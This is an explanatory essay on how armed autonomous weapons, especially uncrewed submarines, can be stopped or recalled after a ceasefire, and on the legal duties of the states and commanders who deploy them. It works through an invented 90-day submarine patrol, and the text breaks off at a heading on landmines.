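# Switching off autonomous weapons when hostilities end, and taking back human control of them

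## Why a weapon may go on fighting after a war has stopped

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Navies have used the simplest kind, the sea mine, for more than a century. Newer kinds fly, and navies are testing uncrewed submarines that can carry weapons far from home.

A war usually pauses when governments agree to a ceasefire, which suspends the fighting without necessarily ending the armed conflict in law, and commanders pass the order down to their crews. A weapon without a crew stops only if it receives a message telling it to, a mechanism inside it ends the mission, or people find it and disable it. Otherwise it keeps following the instructions it had at launch, and will attack a ship even after the ceasefire has begun.

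### What a person gives up at activation

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, an October 2025 position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) that has since been updated, explains how such weapons work. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure heat, sound, movement, shape or other signals from the surroundings. The weapon compares these readings with a "target profile", a general description of a type of target, such as the radar signature of a kind of military vehicle, and applies force when they match. The user has chosen the weapon and accepted the profile but cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where.

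This definition does not require artificial intelligence. The ICRC includes mines, some loitering munitions (aircraft-like weapons that circle until they find a target) and the close-in weapons that warships use against incoming missiles. It excludes weapons that are autonomous only in navigating or in staying locked on to a target that a person has already picked. An autonomous submarine is an uncrewed underwater vehicle that carries out its mission without continuous human direction. It may steer itself for a month, but if it fires only when a human tells it to, it is not an autonomous weapon under this definition.

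Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, they no longer choose each target, but they can still change the mission as long as they have contact with the weapon. According to the ICRC, a human operator supervises almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene, and many of the weapons do not move. A ceasefire poses little difficulty for these weapons because the operator can cancel the attack. Without contact, a weapon continues to operate on the assumptions that its commander made at launch about the enemy, the shipping in the area and the war itself, for as long as it works.

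*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies in the Maritime Environment* (2015), a paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), discusses "lay and wait" missions longer than any navy had tried before, during which political objectives may shift "or a conflict might end". Radio and sound both work badly as links to a submerged vehicle, but UNIDIR also considers whether a navy would want to communicate with one even if it could. Sending fewer messages gives an enemy fewer chances to detect the vehicle, jam it or take it over, but it also gives the navy fewer chances to update the mission, check on the vehicle or find out where it is.

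In *When Robots Rule the Waves?* (2016), the philosopher Robert Sparrow and the military ethicist George Lucas argue that any emission may give away a submarine's presence and location, so an uncrewed submarine has to be able to operate autonomously to be of any use. Better communications equipment would therefore solve only part of the problem, because a navy that could contact its submarine every hour might still prefer not to risk revealing it.

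### Stopping, deactivating, recalling and taking back control

A government that announces it has "switched off" its weapons could mean several things, and they leave the weapon in very different conditions.

- Stopping attacks: the weapon ceases to attack, usually because it has received a stop order, a message that tells it to do so. It may still be armed and moving, and a new order or a fault could start the attacks again.
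- Deactivation: the weapon goes into a state in which it can no longer attack. An order can bring this about, or the weapon's own mechanism can.
- Recall: the weapon ceases attacks and also travels to a place where its owner can recover it. It needs enough energy and working navigation for the trip, and it may make the trip with live weapons on board.
- Taking back control: people regain the ability to understand and change what a working weapon does. They do not merely end its mission.

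A weapon can deactivate without an order in three ways. In self-destruction, a built-in mechanism destroys the weapon after a set time or event. In self-neutralization, a built-in mechanism makes the weapon inoperable but leaves it in one piece. In self-deactivation, the weapon loses an essential component, most often because its battery runs flat. The ICRC wants a new treaty to require human supervision, timely intervention and deactivation, with self-destruction or self-neutralization where necessary.

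These outcomes can differ greatly for an armed submarine. One that has stopped attacking meets the most urgent demand of a ceasefire, but the other side cannot see that it has stopped. If it has instead deactivated and sunk to the seabed, nobody needs to fear an attack from it, but its owner has lost an expensive vessel and someone may one day find live explosives.

Taking back control of a weapon requires much more than stopping it. A stop order can be one short message in one direction. But suppose a commander wants the submarine to keep watching a strait, hold fire unless a new order arrives, and report why it classed a particular trawler as a warship. The commander then has to receive a good deal of information from the submarine, make sense of it, and send new instructions before the situation changes again.

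### A mine, a loitering munition and a submarine on the day of a ceasefire

UNIDIR points out that once a navy has laid a contact mine, no human controls when it detonates or which vessel sets it off. The American Mark 60 Captor, a more complex mine, is a tethered torpedo that lies dormant until a passing object's signature matches one in its memory. Nobody updates those signatures after deployment. Such weapons can outlast a war, and a stop order cannot reach those without a receiver. But the weapons stay roughly where the navy put them as long as their moorings hold, so a navy that kept good records can warn shipping away and send minehunters to the spot.

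A loitering munition, by contrast, can go on fighting only briefly after a ceasefire, because it typically runs out of fuel or battery within hours. Radio also works well in air, so its operators can reach it unless the link is jammed. The Altius, a small aircraft that can carry up to four kilograms of explosive, has an announced range of between 160 and more than 440 kilometres depending on the version, according to Libertad Digital's *Australia arma sus drones submarinos Ghost Shark* (2026). Only the few munitions already in the air when the ceasefire begins are a concern. One of them may still kill someone if jamming has cut its link and it attacks without human approval, but the danger should be over by the next day.

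An autonomous submarine has the long life of a mine and the mobility of a munition, and it is hard to communicate with. Sparrow and Lucas call an autonomous torpedo "a 'swimming' mine" and think that armed uncrewed submarines could do a similar job. But The Next Web's *The US Navy is developing AI-powered submarines that could kill autonomously* (2020) quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, as warning that arming a fully autonomous vehicle risks accidental escalation in a way that sea mines do not. He was responding to CLAWS, a US Navy project for an autonomous undersea weapon system that could control twelve torpedo tubes on a robot submarine without human input.

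Like a mine, an autonomous submarine can lie in wait long after the reason for waiting has gone. It is harder to find, because a minehunter knows where to begin looking, whereas the submarine may be anywhere it could have reached since its last report. Unlike a simple mine, however, it can carry a receiver, rise at set times to listen, and travel to a meeting point. Whether it will do any of this when hostilities end depends on decisions that people made before launch.

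### What navies have asked for, built and armed

Mines, defensive systems on ships and some loitering munitions are in service. On the public evidence, a submarine that roams for months and picks its own targets is still only planned, but the parts for one are becoming available separately, some of them in 2025 and 2026.

The Defence and Security Accelerator's *Competition document* (2019) required British bidders to refit an existing crewed submersible so that it could operate independently for at least three months, up to about 3,000 nautical miles from its starting point. The Ministry of Defence ruled out constant remote control. It wanted a test platform, not a weapon for service, and the three months were a target that no vessel had necessarily met. Bidders also had to explain how they would test "the ability to task, re-task, and abort remotely". Aborting is a way to stop or recall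 the vessel, and re-tasking is a step towards taking back control.

In April 2025 the US Navy asked for an uncrewed submarine with a range of around 1,000 nautical miles. It selected the Dive-XL, made by the defence company Anduril, with a range of about 2,000, according to SlashGear's *The US Navy Wants This Autonomous Sub For Deploying Heavy Payloads*. Range is a poor guide to how long a vehicle can stay out, because one that lies still most of the time uses little energy on propulsion.

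Britain's Excalibur is 12 metres long and displaces 19 tonnes. *Atlantic Bastion plans advancing*, a British government notice from December 2025, describes it as an experimental vessel with a two-year programme of sea trials. The Royal Navy (2025) reported that during an exercise in July 2025, operators in Australia, more than 10,000 miles from Excalibur's home port, communicated with the vessel and controlled it while it was submerged in British waters. This is encouraging for getting a stop order through, but the navy did not report the vessel's depth, the delay, or how the signal crossed the last stretch of water. The operators had also planned the contact in advance, which people planning a ceasefire cannot count on.

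On 13 September 2026 the Royal Navy's uncrewed submarine Excalibur launched an American Mk 48 heavyweight torpedo at a test range in Scotland. It was the first torpedo that either the UK or the US had fired from an uncrewed underwater vehicle, according to Naval Today's *UK's uncrewed submarine fires torpedo in historic AUKUS trial* (2026). AUKUS is the security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The torpedo was an exercise version (Szondy, 2026, *US and UK achieve historic first with drone submarine torpedo launch*). It was too long for Excalibur's payload bay and seems to have hung from a cradle under the hull, according to Military Times' *Royal Navy successfully launches US Mk 48 torpedo from uncrewed submersible* (2026), which calls the launch a proof of concept.

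The trial confirmed that the weapon and vehicle fit together mechanically, electrically and in software. Neither Naval Today nor Military Times reports that Excalibur chose a target. Shephard Media's *AUKUS heavyweight torpedo test raises questions over future armed UUV requirements* treats the firing as a sign that armed uncrewed submarines are starting to move from concept to operational capability. That seems right about the direction of development. The next step, Project CUTLASS, will use the Dive-XL to work on payloads, command and control, and tactics.

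Australia's navy received the first Ghost Shark, a large uncrewed submarine from Anduril's Australian branch, in January 2026 and expects dozens, according to N1's *Otkrivene tri dosad čuvane tajne*, a Croatian report that draws on the Australian broadcaster ABC. On 19 October 2026 the government revealed that the submarines may carry up to twelve sea mines, a swarm of Altius aircraft, or supplies for special forces.

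Accounts differ on how close these payloads are to use. Arthur (2026), in *Australia unveils secretive Ghost Shark underwater drone payloads*, writes that the navy is fielding them. UA.News' *Australia zatwierdziła wyposażenie Ghost Shark w miny i drony*, relaying Channel NewsAsia, reports that the defence industry minister, Pat Conroy, spoke of approval after closed tests. Luck (2026) reprints the ministers' release in *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities*; it refers only to "development and integration". The release is the safer guide, and it supports the claim that the navy has the submarines and that work on arming them is under way, but does not show that an armed Ghost Shark has gone on patrol.

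A Ghost Shark submarine that lays twelve mines and returns to port leaves twelve autonomous weapons behind, even if the submarine itself never selected a target. A stop order to the submarine does not affect the mines, however well it works on the submarine.

### An invented case: a submarine on patrol when the ceasefire begins

Suppose a navy sends an armed uncrewed submarine to an undisclosed place on the high seas. Once on patrol, it can select and attack enemy warships without human approval. To stay hidden, it remains deep and silent except during a scheduled daily listening window, when it rises to a depth where it can receive messages. If it receives a stop order, it sends a short acknowledgement.

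All the values below are assumptions and do not describe a real vessel. The patrol length roughly follows the 2019 British requirement, and the other values are round numbers.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Planned length of the patrol | 90 days |
| Speed when under way | 3 knots |
| Listening windows | One a day |
| Chance of receiving a message in each window, if the receiver works | 80% |
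| Chance that the receiver is dead | 2% |
| Chance that an acknowledgement gets back to the navy | 90% |
| Last known position | Day 20 |
| Ceasefire | Day 30 |

The two figures about reception describe different problems. A message that misses one window may get through in the next. But if the receiver has failed, the submarine won't receive the order even if the navy repeats it every day until the patrol ends.

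On day 30 the navy sends the stop order and gets no reply. The message may have missed the window, or the receiver may have failed weeks ago. The submarine may have obeyed at once and its acknowledgement been lost, or it may have sunk. Headquarters cannot tell from the silence which of these happened. Meanwhile, enemy warships that had avoided those waters are setting course for home through them.

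## When the duty to stop begins, and who bears it

In the invented case, a ceasefire began today and the navy's submarine is not responding to signals. The navy's duty to the enemy crews now sailing home depends partly on what the two governments have agreed, and governments use the terms for such agreements loosely. Bastid, in *The Cease-Fire*, observed that they use "truce", "armistice", "cessation of hostilities" and several other expressions without trying to define them. The table gives working definitions.

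| Term | Meaning | What it changes for a weapon still deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Ceasefire | The parties hold fire, often for a short and fixed time | The owner must keep the weapon from attacking, if the terms cover its area |
| Armistice | The parties suspend military operations by mutual agreement | The same, and the 1907 rules on notifying troops and resuming the fighting apply |
| Cessation of active hostilities | The fighting has stopped and nobody reasonably expects it to resume | Duties to clean up begin, such as releasing prisoners and clearing explosives |
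| General close of military operations | Hostile troop movements have ended as well as the fighting | The law of armed conflict ceases to apply in general, and with it the wartime permission to attack |
| Peace treaty | The states settle the war formally | It is strong evidence that the war is over, and can include terms for recovering weapons |

### What a ceasefire leaves in place

A ceasefire does not necessarily end an armed conflict. In *The Impact of a Ceasefire on the Applicability of International Humanitarian Law* (2025), Jourdan explains that the law of armed conflict applies until the facts show a lasting end, whatever the parties have signed. He takes his test from the ICRC's 2024 opinion paper *How is the term "armed conflict" defined in international humanitarian law?*, which requires the fighting to have ended "with a degree of stability and permanence". Israel and Lebanon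 had a ceasefire from November 2024, but Lebanon told the UN Security Council of more than 816 attacks by land and air, so Jourdan concluded that neither the hostilities nor the military operations had ended.

An enemy warship normally remains a lawful target for as long as the conflict lasts. If an autonomous submarine sinks an enemy frigate during a ceasefire, its owner has broken the ceasefire, and perhaps the UN Charter's ban on the use of force, but the attack does not automatically violate the rules on targeting. Once the conflict has ended, the wartime permission to attack no longer applies, and firing a torpedo could start a new war. Schmitt and Goddard (2017) argue in *International Law and the Military Use of Unmanned Maritime Systems* that hostilities by an uncrewed vessel against another state would start an armed conflict even if the vessel were highly autonomous.

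The date on which a conflict ends is hard to fix. Milanovic (2014), in *The end of application of international humanitarian law*, argues that the law generally stops applying once the conditions that triggered it are gone. The Geneva Conventions mention the cessation of active hostilities and the general close of military operations but, as Milanovic points out, define neither. In the Lieber Institute's *The "General Close of Military Operations" and the End of Armed Conflicts* (2022), law professor Julia Grignon proposes the general close as the test for every kind of armed conflict. Under this test, all parties must have ceased all manoeuvres connected with the conflict, which observers can usually recognise only afterwards.

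On that test, an armed submarine still waiting for enemy warships might be an unfinished military operation. If so, a single vessel that nobody can reach could delay the legal end of a war. The argument is weaker if the submarine's government has renounced the mission and is trying to stop the vessel, because Grignon looks for an intention to engage in combat, and the old instructions no longer reflect what anyone intends.

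A navy cannot count on a peace treaty to give a clear date for the end of a war. In 1949 states still preferred to end wars by treaty, according to Grignon's longer article, *General close of military operations as the benchmark*. But the United States and Germany never signed a peace treaty, notes PILAC, a Harvard programme on the law of armed conflict. *From Treaties to Tweets* (2024) describes how informal, one-sided announcements that a war is over have replaced peace settlements, and argues that this has left conflicts simmering.

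The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 had several possible end dates. The parties started a two-week ceasefire in April, though Iran and Israel briefly kept exchanging fire after the news broke, according to The Maritime Executive's *Iran Confirms Two-Week Ceasefire and a Limited Opening of Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Israeli officials said the ceasefire did not cover Lebanon. President Trump signed a further agreement on 17 June, as AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reported. By 13 July that agreement was fraying, and The Irish Times' *Why has the Iran-US ceasefire memorandum frayed?* (2026) blamed vague wording that left critical issues for later talks. A weapon set to disarm "when the war ends" would have had no usable date. The duty to hold fire has to begin with the ceasefire, and the ceasefire's terms must let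 the owner work out which weapons it covers.

### Notifying a weapon that has no crew

The 1907 Hague Regulations, annexed to the *Convention Respecting the Laws and Customs of War on Land*, contain six articles on armistices. They were written for armies, and as treaty law they apply only if every belligerent has joined the Convention. A court could apply the same rules at sea as custom or by analogy, but it would have to justify doing so.

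Under article 36, an armistice suspends military operations by mutual agreement. If the parties set no end date, either may resume fighting at any time if it gives the agreed warning. A navy therefore has a reason to keep its submarine on station. The article requires the navy to stop the submarine's attacks, but not to recall or disarm it.

Under Article 37, an armistice is either general, covering the belligerents' operations everywhere, or local, covering certain forces within a fixed radius. A general armistice plainly covers a submarine on the high seas. Under a local one, the other side cannot tell whether the submarine is inside the radius, because its position is secret.

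Article 38 matters most for autonomous weapons. It requires the parties to give notice of an armistice "officially and in good time to the competent authorities and to the troops". Hostilities stop immediately after the notice, or on a date the parties have fixed. The drafters assumed that soldiers could obey an armistice once they had heard of it, and might keep shooting in good faith until then.

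The more convincing reading of article 38 is that its "troops" are the people responsible for the submarine. On that reading, their duty to stop began on day 30, when they learned of the ceasefire. Whether they can carry it out is a separate question, which the law deals with under excuses. A navy could argue instead that the submarine is like a remote garrison that the news has not reached, so hostilities there are not yet suspended. But this would turn a rule meant to spread the news quickly into a permission to keep attacking, and the permission would last longest for the weapon with the worst receiver.

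A fixed date is more practical. Diplomats in the age of sail used one to allow for slow communications. The Treaty of Ghent, which ended the War of 1812 between Britain and the United States, gave ships twelve days off much of the North American coast and up to 120 days in the most distant seas. They had to give back any vessels they captured after that. In the invented case, the submarine has a 78% chance of receiving the order in its first listening window, allowing for the possibility that its receiver is dead. After three windows the chance is 97%. If a ceasefire at sea took effect three days after signature, the navy would avoid most of the breaches caused by late messages, but both sides would have three more days to sink each other's ships.

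Article 39 leaves the parties to settle what contact is allowed with and between the inhabitants of the war zone. It is not directly useful for a submarine, but the parties could agree arrangements for warnings and recovery in the same way.

The last two articles deal with violations. Under article 40, a serious violation by one party entitles the other to denounce the armistice and, in urgent cases, to resume hostilities at once. Under article 41, if private persons break the armistice on their own initiative, the injured side may demand only their punishment and, if necessary, compensation. Article 41 does not fit an autonomous submarine that torpedoes a frigate, because a navy launched it to do that. The victim's government would have a strong case under article 40, and one unreachable weapon could give it a lawful reason to restart the war. The navy could reply that an accident it had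 tried to prevent is not a "serious" violation, and its argument would be stronger if it had warned the other side before the torpedo struck.

### Whether the law requires a way to cancel an attack

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, comes closest to an express duty to abort. An attacker must cancel or suspend an attack after learning that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage.

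A ceasefire is not one of these grounds. It may still indirectly affect whether a target is lawful, because an object is a military objective only if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The ICRC counts warships among the objects that are military by nature, but it also stresses that an object whose destruction no longer offers an advantage is not a lawful target. A lawyer could therefore argue against sinking a frigate that is heading home during a ceasefire. That argument is weak in a short truce, when a commander may expect the fighting to resume in two weeks, and gets stronger as the peace becomes more secure.

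Article 57 gives more protection to civilian shipping, which returns when the shooting stops. About 140 ships a day used the Strait of Hormuz before the 2026 war, and in June some 1,500 were waiting inside the Gulf to leave, according to Wyoming Public Media's *With Iran deal, Trump told ships to 'start your engines.'* (2026). A commander who launches a submarine into empty waters on day 0 may have it in a shipping lane by day 35. The ICRC expects the user to allow for every reasonably foreseeable change throughout the operation, and the end of a war is surely foreseeable during a 90-day patrol.

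Schmitt and Goddard point out that this part of the Protocol covers attacks from the sea only if they are directed at targets on land or may affect civilians there. Attacks on ships fall under similar customary rules.

On the ICRC's reading, the duty to cancel affects the design of the weapon. Under this reading, the duty already requires the supervision and deactivation that the ICRC wants a new treaty to require. A weapon that does not allow them must have a mechanism that destroys or neutralizes it, with self-deactivation as a backup. The duty would mean little if a commander could avoid it by choosing a weapon that nobody can stop.

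The narrower reading binds only people who still have the means to cancel. The ICRC's own statement of the duty can support this reading, since it requires people to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend, where feasible means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. Nobody accuses a gun crew of breaking the law because it cannot call back a shell. On this view, once the submarine has dived, its commander has to do only what is still possible, such as repeating the order at every window. Schmitt and Thurnher's general approach in *Out of the Loop* (2013) fits this reading. They accept that some autonomous weapons might be unlawful in themselves, but expect others to be unlawful only when people misuse them.

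The comparison with a shell is weak on timing, because a shell lands before much can change, whereas a submarine may spend two months at sea after its commander's information has gone out of date. The ICRC also argues that choosing an autonomous weapon cannot excuse a commander from a precaution that another weapon would have allowed. That seems right, and it means the main legal judgment is about the decision to launch. On day 30 the commander can owe only what is still possible, but at launch he could have chosen a different weapon, a shorter patrol or a timer.

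It is unsettled whether existing law already requires an abort mechanism. The ICRC acknowledges that states disagree about what limits the present rules impose, and it wants a new treaty partly for that reason. For sea mines, an express rule of this kind has existed since 1907 and requires some of them to become harmless within an hour after the navy loses control of them.

### Whether the state is responsible for the attack

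Suppose the submarine sinks a frigate on day 33. The International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law, set out the general rules on the owner's responsibility in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Under these rules, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

It is easier to establish who bears the duty to stop than when it begins. A navy is an organ of the state, and the state is responsible for its conduct even when its members exceed their authority or disobey instructions. The Hague Convention of 1907 also makes a belligerent responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". An autonomous submarine is not a person, but people chose, programmed and launched it. The ICRC likewise says that a human always makes the decision to attack, whatever technical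 tasks the machine carries out afterwards.

A state that promises to suspend its military operations promises a result, and those operations include the ones already under way. The owner's better objection, about timing, therefore goes too far. The navy launched the submarine 30 days before the ceasefire, and a state breaches an obligation only if the obligation binds it when the act takes place. There would be no breach if the launch were the only relevant act, but the state must also suspend the submarine's operation once the ceasefire begins. Otherwise a government could launch a hundred such submarines just before a truce and let them keep fighting without breaking its promise.

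After a breach, a state must end any continuing wrongful conduct, offer assurances of non-repetition if the circumstances require them, and make full reparation. A navy that pays for a frigate still cannot honestly assure anyone that the submarine will not strike again while the submarine remains silent and armed. It therefore has to keep trying to stop the weapon and keep ships away from it.

The navy's most likely defence is force majeure. Under article 23 of the Commission's text, this excuses a state when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control makes compliance materially impossible. The defence fails if the state's conduct, alone or with other factors, brought about the situation, or if the state had accepted the risk of it.

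Both exceptions seem to weaken the navy's defence here. The navy estimated a 2% chance that the receiver would fail, so it can hardly call the failure unforeseen, and it launched anyway. However, the Commission's commentary says that a state that contributed to the problem unwittingly and in good faith may still rely on force majeure, as long as its contribution did not make the event any less unforeseen. The defence would be credible if the submarine had two independent receivers and a tested timer, and a collision with a cargo ship destroyed all three, but it would probably fail if the submarine had one receiver and no timer.

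Even a successful plea of impossibility excuses a state only from what it cannot do, and the state may still owe compensation. A navy that cannot reach its submarine, for example, can still warn the other side.

### Whether the commander has committed a crime

The state may have to pay compensation even if no individual is guilty of a crime, because criminal liability generally depends on what a person intended and knew. The ICRC's position paper does not cover accountability, but the 1998 Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court broadly indicates when the commander would be criminally liable.

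The Statute does not list breaking a ceasefire as a war crime in itself. If the submarine sinks an enemy warship on day 33, while the conflict legally continues, the commander who launched it in good faith has probably not committed a war crime. If it sinks a ferry, the natural charge is intentionally directing an attack against civilians. A prosecutor would have to prove that intention, and a wrong classification by the submarine's software would not prove it.

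Prosecutors sometimes rely on command responsibility, under which a military commander can be liable if he should have known that his forces were committing crimes and did not take the necessary measures. The doctrine does not easily apply to a commander whose only "subordinate" was an autonomous submarine, because it concerns subordinates who commit crimes and a machine cannot commit one.

His legal position changes if he makes a culpable choice. Suppose he learns on day 31 that a passenger ship is about to enter the patrol area, knows that the submarine will attack anything of that size, and withholds the stop order and the warning to protect the submarine's position. Under the Statute, a person can intend a consequence if he is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. A prosecutor would still have to show that his silence fits the definition of a crime, but would no longer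 be dealing with a mere accident. National military law covers more conduct, since many armed forces punish disobedience and neglect of duty. A commander who simply forgot to send the order is more likely to face a court martial at home than a trial in The Hague.

### A warship without a crew

No state has sovereignty over the high seas, so an uncrewed submarine's protection there depends on its legal status. Under article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship must belong to a state's armed forces, carry external marks of nationality, be commanded by a commissioned officer and have a crew under military discipline. Schmitt and Goddard conclude that, on a plain reading, an uncrewed vessel cannot meet the last condition, and that counting remote control as command would also stretch the definition. They consider it unsettled whether such a vessel is a ship at all.

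Only warships may exercise belligerent rights, above all the right to use force against the enemy. Schmitt and Goddard avoid the question of whether an armed uncrewed vessel is a warship by treating it as a means of warfare, which a navy may use wherever it could lawfully use a torpedo, missile or mine. They add that a warship exercising its rights through such a vessel must have enough control over it that the warship is still the one exercising them. A submarine that left port by itself and has been out of contact for ten days seems more like a mine than a vessel under a warship's control.

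Other states may not board or seize a ship on government, non-commercial service, even if it is not a warship. The United States claims the same protection for its uncrewed craft, whether or not they are ships. Germany's naval manual grants immunity to an uncrewed vessel to the extent that it is controlled from an immune ship, so a submarine that nobody controls would have a weak claim to immunity. Schmitt and Goddard think the American position is sound, because state property in general has immunity.

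One test case is from December 2016, when Chinese forces seized an underwater vehicle that the USNS Bowditch was operating 50 nautical miles off the Philippine coast. The United States called the vehicle a "sovereign immune vessel". China returned it five days later, which ended the dispute without a legal ruling.

A neutral navy that found the submarine on day 35 should therefore leave it alone, unless the navy had to defend ships against an attack. Immunity does not apply between the belligerents, so during the fighting the enemy could destroy the submarine or take it as booty of war. The ceasefire complicates this because hunting the submarine is a military operation, and the parties have just suspended those. The owner might welcome the sinking of its lost submarine or call it a violation. The parties can prevent that dispute by stating in the ceasefire terms who may approach an unresponsive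 weapon.

### Whether a secret patrol area must stay secret

In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice did not establish who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because it found that Albania must have known of the minefield and should have notified shipping and warned the approaching warships.

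The Court based this duty on elementary considerations of humanity, the freedom of maritime communication, and every state's obligation not to knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states. The first two grounds apply on the high seas, but the one about territory does not. Britain had to prove knowledge by inference, but knowledge is easy to prove in the invented case because the navy launched the submarine itself.

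A later judgment, *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), extends the duty closer to the high seas. The case concerned mines that the United States had laid near Nicaraguan ports. The International Court of Justice held that a state breaches the humanitarian principles behind the 1907 convention on sea mines if it lays mines without any warning in any waters where foreign ships have a right of access or passage.

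Both cases concerned mines, which stay roughly where they are. Navies have always kept submarine patrols secret in wartime, and other states have not treated that secrecy as unlawful, so the two judgments should not be read as requiring a navy to publish the position of every armed submarine. But the purpose of secrecy is to let a vessel fight or defend itself. After the ceasefire this submarine has no permission to fight, and if it cannot receive orders, it endangers passing ships much as an unmarked mine does. The case for a duty to warn is strong from that point, though no court has decided the question.

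The warning also has to be useful. At 3 knots the submarine could have travelled 720 nautical miles between its last known position on day 20 and the ceasefire on day 30. A circle of that radius covers about 1.6 million square nautical miles, and no ship's master can do much with a warning about so large an area. The navy would have to disclose the patrol area it assigned and say that the submarine may have strayed outside it, but would not have to reveal the submarine's design, sensors or exact route. Shipowners would want at least that much information. In June 2026 a spokesman for the International Chamber of Shipping told NPR that confidence in the Strait of Hormuz depended partly on "confirmation" that the transit areas contained no mines.

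### The duties in the invented case, by date

- Day 0, before launch: the navy reviews whether the weapon can be used lawfully, as article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires of its parties. The commander considers whether a weapon that he could cancel would do the job. The ICRC would also require a way to deactivate the submarine or a mechanism that does so without an order, but states disagree about whether existing law demands this.
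- Days 1 to 29: the commander follows changes in civilian traffic and does everything feasible to cancel the mission if they make further attacks unlawful.
- Day 29, while diplomats settle the terms: no rule obliges the navy to ask for a later starting date at sea or for an agreed recovery procedure, but this is its best chance to get them.
- Day 30, when the ceasefire begins: the state must stop its attacks. The navy notifies everyone responsible for the submarine and sends the stop order.
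- Day 30, when the listening window closes without a reply: the navy keeps sending the order. Enemy warships are already on their way through the area, so it should warn their government and neutral shipping at once. This duty rests on a strong argument from the mine cases and is not settled law.
- Any later day on which the submarine attacks: the state owes reparation unless it can establish a valid excuse, and must do what it can to prevent another attack. The other side may denounce the ceasefire if the violation is serious.
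- Day 90, the planned end of the patrol: the date has no legal effect by itself. The navy should maintain its warning until it has recovered the submarine or has good evidence that the weapons on board can no longer attack.
- The day on which the conflict ends in law, which people may identify only in retrospect: the submarine's targets are now the warships of a state at peace with its owner, and an attack on one of them could begin a new armed conflict.

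## Rules that require a weapon to have a way of being switched off

Most of the duties in the invented case fall on people. Only a few rules concern the weapon itself, requiring its makers to ensure that it becomes harmless at some point. The oldest, from 1907, covers sea mines and torpedoes. Later treaty rules cover landmines, and an American directive covers autonomous weapons in general. States meeting in Geneva have spent three years drafting a measure on deactivation, but it is not yet binding.

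### Mines and torpedoes under the 1907 convention

Russia and Japan both laid sea mines during their war of 1904 and 1905, and many of the mines broke loose. At the Hague peace conference of 1907, the delegate of China, which had been neutral, reported that drifting mines had killed five to six hundred of his countrymen. The conference adopted Hague Convention VIII on "automatic submarine contact mines", in which "submarine" simply means underwater. Article 1 contains three rules on design:

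- An unanchored mine must become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid it ceases to control it.
- An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose from its mooring.
- A torpedo must become harmless if it misses its target.

Article 3 requires navies to do their utmost to make anchored mines harmless within a limited time. If they stop watching the mines, they must notify shipowners and governments of the danger zones as soon as military needs allow. Under article 5, each power must do its utmost at the end of the war to remove the mines it laid. If it laid anchored mines off the enemy's coast, it must tell the enemy where they are, and each side must clear its own waters.

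An anchored mine may therefore stay armed for a long time with no one in contact with it. The convention is much stricter about drifting mines, because ships cannot avoid mines whose position nobody knows.

The convention covers only mines that explode on contact, whereas many later types react to a ship's magnetic field or noise. It applies only if every belligerent has joined it. The duty to remove mines begins at the close of the war, so the ceasefire on day 30 does not trigger it. That duty is only to do one's "utmost", so a navy that tries hard and fails has still complied.

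The San Remo Manual, a restatement of the law of naval warfare that a group of lawyers and naval officers completed in 1994, fills some of these gaps. It covers other types of mine, requires a mine to neutralize itself if its owner loses control of it, and says the duty to remove mines begins at the cessation of active hostilities. The manual is good evidence of what many experts thought the law was, but it is not a treaty, and a state may disagree with it.

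### Whether the submarine is a mine, a torpedo launcher or a vessel

The 1907 drafters did not foresee a machine that travels to a patrol area, waits there and fires torpedoes at ships it has selected. Their rules would impose different requirements on it depending on which of their categories it most resembles.

| If the submarine counts as | What the 1907 rules would require | Position on day 30 of the invented case |
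|---|---|---|
| An unanchored mine | It becomes harmless within an hour after its owner loses control | It should already have disarmed, on a strict reading |
| An anchored mine | It becomes harmless if it leaves its place, and the owner gives notice of the danger zone | It may stay armed inside its patrol area |
| A torpedo launcher | Each torpedo becomes harmless after a miss | It may stay armed anywhere |
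| A vessel | Nothing, apart from the rules on any torpedoes it fires and any mines it lays | It may stay armed, and the people in charge of it must stop it |

There is a reasonable case for treating the submarine as an unanchored mine, since it moves, nobody knows exactly where it is, and it attacks whatever matches its instructions. But it is hard to decide when the navy loses control. If control means being in contact, the navy loses it each time the submarine leaves its daily listening window. The submarine could then stay armed for only an hour after each window, or about 4% of the time, which would effectively ban this kind of patrol. If the navy loses control only when a scheduled message fails to arrive, the submarine would still disarm very early, on the fifth day on average, because it misses one message in five even with a working receiver. A navy could avoid both results by claiming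 that it controls the submarine as long as the submarine follows its instructions, but then the rule would have no effect until something broke.

The way navies use torpedoes gives more support to the second view, that the submarine is only a launcher. Excalibur carried a torpedo that crewed submarines also fire, and the torpedo was the weapon. But on a crewed submarine a person decides to fire, while in the hypothetical case the launcher selects the target. Navies class the American Captor as a mine, although it too releases a torpedo.

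If the submarine is a vessel, the convention adds almost nothing, because the law of naval warfare relies on a crew to receive and obey an order. Schmitt and Goddard avoid this problem by treating an uncrewed vessel as a means of warfare, whether or not it counts as a ship, but their approach provides no rule on switching the vessel off.

The anchored mine seems the best comparison. A patrol area, like a mooring, keeps the weapon in a place that its owner knows and can announce. By analogy, the submarine should disarm if it strays outside its area. The navy should also give notice of the area once it can no longer supervise the submarine, and should recover the submarine after the war. These duties are demanding but still allow a patrol of several weeks.

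This remains an analogy because the submarine is not a contact mine, and the text of article 1 would support a government that denied the article applied to it. The position is much clearer for a submarine that lays mines, as Australia's Ghost Shark may do. However the submarine itself is classified, the convention applies to the mines if they go off on contact and all the belligerents are parties to it.

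### The figures for landmines

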